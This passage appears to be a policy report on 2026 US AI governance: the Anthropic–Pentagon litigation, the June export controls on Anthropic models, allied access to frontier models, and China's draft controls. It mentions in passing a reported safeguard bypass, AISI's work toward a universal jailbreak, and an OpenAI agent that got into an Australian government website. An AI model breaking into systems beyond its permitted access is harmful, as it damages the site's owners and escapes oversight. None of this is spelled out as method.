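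As De Mooy describes them, two other bills focus more on oversight than on stopping a release. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers to disclose more about their models, test their security and accept independent audits. It would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the Diffusion Rule. De Mooy considers this threshold useful as a first screen but a poor measure of danger. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. These notices would have helped Congress follow the summer's break-ins, but only after they happened.

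The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address "some of these critical issues", so it evidently wanted Congress to go further. Its own proposal would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. These limits would apply whichever legal power the government used, including when it restricted open models.

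De Mooy's framework would set a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model. To delay the release longer, officials would have to name a legal power and explain why they needed it. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different government authority.

A deadline might have helped Anthropic more in June than access to the courts, because the controls ended a week after Legion LegalTech sued, leaving the judge little time to rule. But officials may still have serious doubts when a deadline arrives. That risk is easier to accept with a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, than with open weights.

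### The accord of 29 September

Congress had not settled these questions when Trump turned to another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, after a meeting at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The press also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to keep strong internal controls on their models, have independent auditors check them and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is not legally enforceable.

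The accord suits the problem of runaway agents better than the secret framework does, because an auditor can examine how a company runs its tests long before a model is ready for release. How much it helps will depend on how independent the auditors are and what they can see. An auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report a serious failure, and the accord provides no legal penalty for ignoring one. Its commitments also cover only the companies, not the officials who review their models, so developers still had no public standard for when the government would ask them to hold a model back.

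## The charge of political motive and how developers and officials answered it

Without a public standard for holding a model back, outsiders could not easily tell a security decision from a political one. Critics suspected that the administration had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to punish Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. David Sacks, the president's adviser, denied this and accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to get regulation that suits its business.

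Nolan quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, as unsure whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Lawfare is the use of law as a weapon, in this case to punish Anthropic.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using special versions called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Neither side disputed these facts in court, and they come from Judge Rita Lin's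 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

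Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

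Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the supply-chain designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

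Some officials who handled the June directive had followed Trump's order in March. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and several Commerce Department offices removed them from their systems.

### The ruling in California

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. In both, it alleged that the government was retaliating against it for its speech about AI safety.

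Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on the California case on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

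Government lawyers said that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. They argued that if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms quietly, it would have seen the same risk. Lin disagreed, mainly because of what officials had written at the time. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote after both men had announced their decisions. Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

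The technical argument also changed. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude is in itself no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

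Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority. She rejected a claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, saying it would not lightly interfere with military procurement during an armed conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

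The law in the Washington case covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude can be a supply-chain risk even if the company means well. The majority's test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

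The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation had violated the company's right to free speech. The rulings differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond what either law allows and were harder to defend as security measures. Still, the two courts disagreed about retaliation in much the same dispute, so Lin's finding does not settle the question even for the events of February.

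On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. The prediction was based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. While the request was pending, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider measures remained in effect.

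Neither court ruled on the June directive. Anthropic's cases concern what officials did in February and March, and a finding that some of them retaliated then does not prove that others did so in June.

### What the developers said about June

Anthropic was much milder about the June directive than about the Pentagon's measures. On 12 June it called the directive "a misunderstanding" and promised to comply. It objected to the process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law and through a procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop essentially all new frontier releases. The warning comes close to a complaint of unequal treatment, but Anthropic did not accuse anyone of revenge.

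In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic alleged retaliation from its first court filings. Amodei had been blunter in an internal memo, reportedly from 27 February, that later leaked. According to Lin's summary, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its limits. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater".

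Anthropic may have thought that the June case was different. Officials had little time to examine the finding, so they may have misunderstood it. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's risk assessment had also rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have cleared up if asked.

But Anthropic also needed the Commerce Department's permission to bring its models back, and accusing officials of a vendetta would not have helped. It had been similarly careful in public while suing the Pentagon, when it said it was focused on "working productively with the government", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Its restraint in June is therefore weak evidence that it trusted the officials' motives.

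OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but said this kind of government approval should not become the "long-term default". This objection to the approval system did not address whether officials had singled out Anthropic.

Amazon did not address motive either. In its short statement about advising governments on security, it did not say whether it thought the officials' response was proportionate. Google and Microsoft later worked with Anthropic and Amazon on the proposed system for rating jailbreaks, which also does not cover why the government acted.

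Some employees were more outspoken. Anthropic (2026) lists OpenAI and Google employees among the supporters of its Washington case against the Pentagon. They acted in a personal capacity, so their support is weak evidence of their employers' views.

### How officials answered

Sacks gave the fullest denial in his 13 June post. According to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, he accused Amodei of refusing a "reasonable safety request" and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities, that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that the ball was "in Anthropic's court".

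The tone was very different from February, when Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again and Hegseth had called his decision final. Sacks told the company how it could get the controls lifted, and they were lifted within three weeks. But he was not a neutral witness, since he had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic and was defending the administration.

An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. The official said the company's behaviour had created a lack of trust, and that it had not taken the request seriously enough given what officials had told it to expect before the launch. People at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House reportedly thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more. A source close to the company disputed this.

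The Pentagon had also relied on distrust of Anthropic. In Lin's view, that was the government's only remaining reason specific to the company by August, and it depended largely on Anthropic's criticism in the press. The distrust in June was about how Anthropic handled a security finding, which is a much better reason for the government to step in, because a developer that brushes off warnings is more dangerous than one that investigates them.

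However, the official's explanation makes the directive partly a judgment on the company's conduct. A Washington policy expert described it to Fox Business as "government messaging 101", saying officials will be tough on a company that leads the public debate on AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem. If that is correct, politics played a part in June, but the aim was to set an example for other developers, not to take revenge for the Pentagon dispute.

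### Was the directive a punishment?

Lin assessed whether the Pentagon's measures were retaliation by looking at what officials said, when they gave their reasons, and how well the measures fit the danger they cited. Judged on similar evidence, the June directive looks considerably less like a punishment than those measures did.

| Evidence | Pentagon measures | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' words at the time | Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric | Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence |
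| Earlier sign of a specific danger | No documented supply-chain concern before the dispute | Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards |
| Written reasons | A four-page memo, written after the public announcements | No published findings |
| Treatment of OpenAI | It made a Pentagon deal within hours | Officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later |
| Outcome | The government was still defending the designation in November | Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days |

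The earlier conflict shows that some powerful people were hostile to Anthropic. Trump reportedly approved the June restrictions himself, and Bessent was involved both times. But relations had improved in the spring. Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos around then. The government also helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Officials looking to hurt the company could have objected then.

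This makes a long-planned punishment unlikely, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have been quicker to assume bad faith when Amodei told them the finding was minor. This version of the charge is more plausible, but also much harder to prove or disprove.

The lack of written findings is as consistent with haste or secrecy as with a pretext. Lin learned how thin the file on the Pentagon's designation was because the government had to give it to the courts. Nobody outside the government has seen the file on the June directive, which might be equally thin or might contain classified evidence.

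The order was aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence, but its bar on foreign nationals also covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own staff. Lin treated a similar mismatch as evidence against the Pentagon, whose measures reached agencies with no role in national security. In June, however, officials wanted both models offline, and the bar achieved that because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The order's breadth shows how much officials wanted the models withdrawn, but it does not establish their motive.

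The bar on Anthropic's foreign employees is harder to justify, because it could keep out people the company needed to fix the problem. Spite could explain it, but officials may also have been careless, since the deemed-export rule covers foreign employees by default. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees when he allowed Mythos 5 to return.

Amazon's warning is the best evidence against the charge of political motive. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little reason to invent a flaw. Officials were reacting to a real finding, but their reaction may still have been disproportionate. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the finding for Anthropic, wrote that it "should never have triggered an export control", according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If she was right, officials either overestimated the danger or had another reason to act, but it is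 unclear from her assessment which was the case.

The request to OpenAI shows that officials were worried about more than one company, but it is weaker evidence that they treated companies equally. OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model, while Anthropic received an order, backed by the threat of criminal penalties, about models people were already using. OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused. By then critics were already accusing officials of targeting Anthropic, which gave the officials a reason to look even-handed. Officials had also left the comparable GPT-5.5 on the market.

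Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic added a new classifier, so the company could satisfy them with a technical change. This is evidence that officials did not want to ruin Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that they did not want to discipline it, because the settlement also included promises about future models. Government lawyers had argued similarly in the Pentagon case that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish Anthropic's speech. Lin replied that a quiet deal after a public punishment would support the claim of retaliation.

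On the public evidence, Amazon's finding probably prompted the directive, and the earlier quarrel may have made officials less patient. The legal test for retaliation is whether officials would have done the same thing without a retaliatory motive. There is no comparable case to show whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter to another developer after the same finding and the same answer on the phone.

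### The documents that could settle it

If Anthropic had sued over the directive, some of the evidence might have become public. When a company claims that officials violated the Constitution, judges may look beyond the file an agency chooses to submit. Lin did so in the Pentagon case, and Michael's "very close" email was among the evidence she considered. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, so no court has asked for the equivalent documents.

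The most useful document would be the evaluation that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS mentioned to Congress in July, and its date matters. If government testers had concluded before the letter was sent that Amazon's technique unlocked unusual hacking skills, the charge of punishment would be much weaker. An evaluation written after the letter would look more like Michael's memo.

Early drafts of Lutnick's letter would also help. A draft from before Fable 5 came out, when the NSA was reportedly already asking for export controls, would show that Amazon's warning did not cause the directive. It would settle the question of motive only if it also included the NSA's reasons. Fear of a foreign group using Mythos would support the officials' account, and complaints about Amodei's politics would support the critics.

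Messages between the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on 11 and 12 June could contain direct evidence for or against a political motive. A remark about the Pentagon lawsuit would strengthen the charge, particularly if it came from someone who took part in the decision. It would also matter whether officials discussed narrower measures, such as restricting only Fable 5 or giving Anthropic a few days to block the technique. A lack of hostile messages would weaken the charge but not disprove it, because much of the argument took place by phone.

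### The charge that Anthropic wants favourable regulation

Sacks had accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" about AI to attempt regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The usual reasoning is that alarming claims create demand for rules, and that complying with them costs less for a big company that already has safety staff than for a small one that has to hire them. A developer's voluntary limits can also help it, since lawmakers may require them of everyone.

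Amodei had answered this charge in a public statement in October 2025. He pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because so many of them are its customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but it does not rule out that the company hopes for an advantage over rivals of its own size that have invested less in safety.

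In June Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, writing that the company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation and now claimed that a way around its safeguards was not serious. The two positions are compatible if the bypass did not give access to the model's most dangerous skills, but Anthropic was asking officials to take that on trust.

Sacks had changed his emphasis too. Each side found the risks of AI more convincing when they supported the outcome it wanted. Sacks had long complained that Anthropic exaggerated those risks, but he was now defending an emergency order based on them.

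Anthropic's limits on military use are a poor fit for the capture theory because they were contract terms that did not bind any competitor. They also hurt the company's business. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of working with it. If Anthropic meant the limits to win friendly treatment from the government, they had failed badly by March.

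A costly stand can still help a company, for instance by attracting customers and employees who admire it. The government cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because her temporary order had protected the company during that time.

The August voluntary framework is a better example of the regulatory capture Sacks described, because the largest developers had a say in it and open-source developers largely did not. But if this was capture, Anthropic's main competitors benefited too, and the administration chose whom to invite.

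Anthropic's statement of 12 June is evidence against the cruder form of the charge, that the company wanted only rules that hurt its rivals. On the day the government shut down Anthropic's newest models, the company repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe ones. A company with that motive could easily have used the shutdown as an excuse to drop that position. But Anthropic also asked for a law to define the power, and a developer of its size could expect some influence over how Congress wrote it.

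## Allied governments lose and regain access, June to October 2026

The June directive made no exception for America's allies. Its bar on foreign nationals applied equally to Australian and Chinese security agencies, although Australia had been warning about AI-enabled hacking alongside the United States.

### Australia's two weeks with Mythos

Australia's national security agencies and the people who defend its critical infrastructure got access to Mythos Preview about two weeks before the directive, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Press reports often treat the Mythos models as one, so it is hard to tell what the agencies lost. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, so it did not forbid Anthropic to keep supplying the older model. But Mythos 5 had replaced Mythos Preview three days before the letter, and the Australians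 had probably moved to it or were about to.

Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported in early July that the Australian public had Fable 5 back, while Australia's agencies were still waiting for Mythos. Anthropic had so far restored Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations and gave no date for restoring it to foreign partners. In September it limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations as well. Australia's agencies therefore did not have Mythos 5.1 at its launch, though they may have regained Mythos 5 by then.

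Under the late June terms, an Australian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but Australia's own cyber defenders could not.

The Australian government complained very little in public. A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, said it was working with American and other partners on the "implications of frontier AI models" and remained committed to the relationship. Because the agency relies on American intelligence every day, it has good reason to keep such a dispute private, so its mild statement is weak evidence of how much losing access mattered.

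### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent several days lobbying Washington to restore British access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, and officials indicated that they would more likely lift the controls for every country at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The controls were lifted in roughly that way on 30 June.

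Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes his remarks and similar ones from elsewhere in Europe. Carns was right about the effect on Britain, but American customers also lost the models.

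SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* states that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced a system for verifying nationality. This is probably a mistake. Anthropic's account describes a new classifier, and no nationality rule remained to enforce after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The confusion may come from Anthropic's privacy policy, which by then let the company collect data on users' citizenship.

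### The White House asks to test first

Britain still had one advantage over other allies. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, Sandle reported for Reuters in August. Kanishka Narayan, promoted to the cabinet as AI minister by the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said this gave Britain a window into frontier AI development. But the agreements gave AISI no legal right to access any model.

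In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in limiting GPT-5.6. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners got them, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

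Politico, Bloomberg and Reuters described this as a request, and none reported a legal instrument behind it, though some later accounts call it an order or a ban. But after the events of June, a developer could not be sure that refusing would be safe. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek retelling of the Politico story, describes a choice between shutting out a well-funded government tester and risking the White House's displeasure.

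The request also helped settle whether an allied testing body counts as one of the "other trusted partners" that the June executive order makes wait up to 30 days for a covered model. In September the White House treated AISI as one, at least in making it wait.

A 30-day wait could take away most of the time AISI has to test a model before its public release. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before its partners get it, then releases it to the public 13 days later, as OpenAI did after the GPT-5.6 preview. AISI would have 43 days to test the model and report problems if it started at the same time as the US government, but only 13 if it had to wait for the partner stage.

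### Which models AISI lost

Mythos 5.1 is the only model named in press reports as withheld from AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute did not have it. Anthropic did not explain the decision to AISI, according to Bloomberg, but said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI might therefore have lacked access to Mythos 5.1 even if the White House had not singled out the British testers.

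OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was not affected. According to De Zoete's letter, AISI had tested Astra before its release, which began on 3 September. The results that appeared on 28 September, three days after news of the request spread, came from this earlier testing, so they don't show that OpenAI ignored the request or that the White House had already dropped it.

AISI's testing of Astra before release casts doubt on the official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model. If the policy did cover Astra, American officials must either have finished with the model early enough for AISI to test it before release or have made an exception. The policy may also have been newer than the official suggested. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, repeats the official's reason for the request, but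 neither Reuters nor Politico gives a start date for the policy.

### The reversal in October

On Sunday 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its position after lobbying by Narayan. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to Reuters' summary, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

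Narayan confirmed the news in a speech at Imperial College London the next day. The British government announced that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) by the Emirati news agency WAM. One of these models was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The September request did not name Google, so it is unclear whether the company had been holding Argon back. The announcement did not mention Mythos 5.1, the one model that AISI was known to lack.

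The confirmation came from London, and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. It is unclear whether the White House dropped its demand to test first or only promised to finish sooner. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, which suggests that the agreement depended more on personal diplomacy than on a settled rule.

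Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had written that it was unclear whether Britain would get access to the most powerful AI, and on what terms. The October agreement gave AISI access for the time being but did not clarify the terms.

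### The European Union can keep a model out but not bring one in

The June directive alarmed European politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president in 2027, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The European Union (EU) had less access to lose than Britain or Australia, since the euro area's large banks still had no access to the most capable models in July. But Fable 5 had been on general sale, so European users, like users elsewhere, had to wait for its return.

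On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer does not comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

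This power is of little use to a government that wants more access. The Commission can remove a dangerous model from the European market, but it cannot make an American company offer a model there. If Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the model is probably not on the EU market, and the Commission would struggle to justify a demand to examine it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, are a harder case. Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, and the Commission could argue that this entitles it to evaluate the underlying model, including its hacking skills. Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 with its safeguards is the only product it offers there. If the Commission won while a directive like June's was in force, Anthropic would face a European demand for access that the US government prohibited it from granting.

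The EU's own rules may also delay access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith attributes the delays to "regulatory friction", but the count doesn't show how many of them regulation caused.

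### Why allies wanted the models, and why Washington wanted them first

The main argument for sharing access is that allies defend much of the same software, so shutting them out leaves fewer people looking for flaws in it. In October someone using OpenAI's tools discovered a serious flaw in PHP, which experts estimate about 70% of websites use. A British team with the same tools could have found such a flaw as easily as an American one, and the repair would have protected both countries.

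Two British government pilots used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems, which gives some idea of the benefit. Narayan also said that the time taken to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight, but he credited a central monitoring service for that. The faster repairs may matter more, because finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until someone fixes it. They also suggest that an ally without the newest model can still improve its defences considerably.

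The argument for giving AISI access is different and, on balance, stronger. AISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Its early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was useful to American officials as well. AISI also publishes many of its results, whereas the Trump administration had reportedly told its own testing centre to stop publishing. Delaying AISI's access therefore reduces what the American public can learn about American models.

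Washington's strongest reason for going first is that a model able to find thousands of flaws can find them in American government systems, which the administration wanted to repair before anyone abroad had the tool. Even friendly governments spy on one another, and each new group of users adds another way for access to leak. The June dispute over the South Korean telecoms company showed that officials and Anthropic could disagree about which foreign partners were safe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

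These points justify some caution, but they apply more to some users than to others. Irving's warning concerns the developers' own security, and AISI can test a hosted model without holding its weights. A few government testers are also much less likely to misuse a model than the public, and OpenAI began offering Astra to the public within weeks of AISI's tests. A short head start could let American agencies repair their most important systems. An open-ended delay is harder to defend, because vendors often take months to fix a flaw and the government could always say it needed more time.

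The official's first reason for the policy, that the developers are "American companies", is about ownership and would apply even to a harmless model. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had been blunter, ending her X post confirming the June directive with "American First. Always". Such remarks make it harder for allies to believe that security is the only consideration.

### Building a model, borrowing one or planning for a shutdown

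The directive strengthened calls for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to develop or at least control the AI it depends on. In Australia, the digital consultant Craig Thomler warned that countries without it risked becoming the "have nots" of the world economy. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University said that regaining Fable 5 was welcome but that access to foreign models "is not the same as AI sovereignty".

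Governments had begun pursuing these policies before the directive. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* sets out the case that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, had already made. In early June the Commission proposed measures to strengthen Europe's chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, and Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims a week before the directive. The directive gave supporters of these policies a vivid example.

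Building a frontier model is the most complete answer, but also the slowest and most expensive. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models. Even a domestic model might not escape American control, because a future administration could revive the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

A downloaded Chinese model would be much cheaper, and Washington cannot switch it off. The best open models were only months behind the closed ones in cyber skills, and some companies turned to Chinese models in June. A security agency would have more reason to hesitate, because it would have to trust a model built in a country whose hackers it is trying to keep out. Running the model on isolated machines would stop it from sending data to China but would not reveal whether it had been trained to overlook certain flaws.

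For most organisations, a backup plan makes more sense than either. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie quoted by Bracy, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they would for other business interruptions. A hospital, for example, could keep a second supplier and regularly check that its software works with both. Keeping a second supplier costs far less than building a model, but it helps less if both suppliers are American and the US government restricts both at once. It also cannot replace a model with capabilities that no other supplier offers.

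Narayan wanted Britain to develop more technology of its own. He suggested that it use its experience in chip design to create tools for verifying that AI systems follow the rules. Britain would then have something other countries need without having to match the largest American developers. He said he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on technologies it "cannot understand or control", according to Free Press Journal's *British Indian AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Warns Of ‘Inevitable’ Cyber Breach* (2026).

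### Britain seeks legal powers

In the same speech, Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, reduce the risks AI poses to essential services, and review incidents afterwards to learn what had gone wrong. An OpenAI agent had recently got into an Australian government website, and Narayan thought Britain's defences would probably fail too.

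Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Her criticism was fair at the time, since ministers had mostly promised to consider measures.

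On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry. Under the government's proposals, Britain would share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other Five Eyes countries, which include the United States.

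In an opinion piece opposing the way the government introduced the clause, Smith describes a much broader power. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refuse. The law could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model, even if the model was open-weight and the energy company had built on it without the developer's involvement. The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide discretion over how to pursue it. That discretion makes Smith's complaint about scrutiny persuasive. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to debate it, on 26 October.

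Some members of the House of Lords wanted AISI to have a basis in law. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that, before the October changes, Lord Tarassenko had proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Such powers might have helped in September, when the White House had only made a request, because a developer with a legal duty to let AISI test its model would have had a good reason to decline that request. A developer facing both a British duty and a formal American export-control order would have had to choose which country's law to break. In June, Anthropic obeyed the American order within hours.

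## China's draft export ban, open models and the encryption warning, October to December 2026

American restrictions keep AI hacking capabilities from attackers only until attackers can get them elsewhere. By autumn 2026 the most obvious alternative was China, whose developers publish the weights of many of their best models. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed its own export controls.

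### What Beijing would ban and what it would license

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the entries most relevant to hacking and frontier models, as summarised in the law firm Akin's note *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

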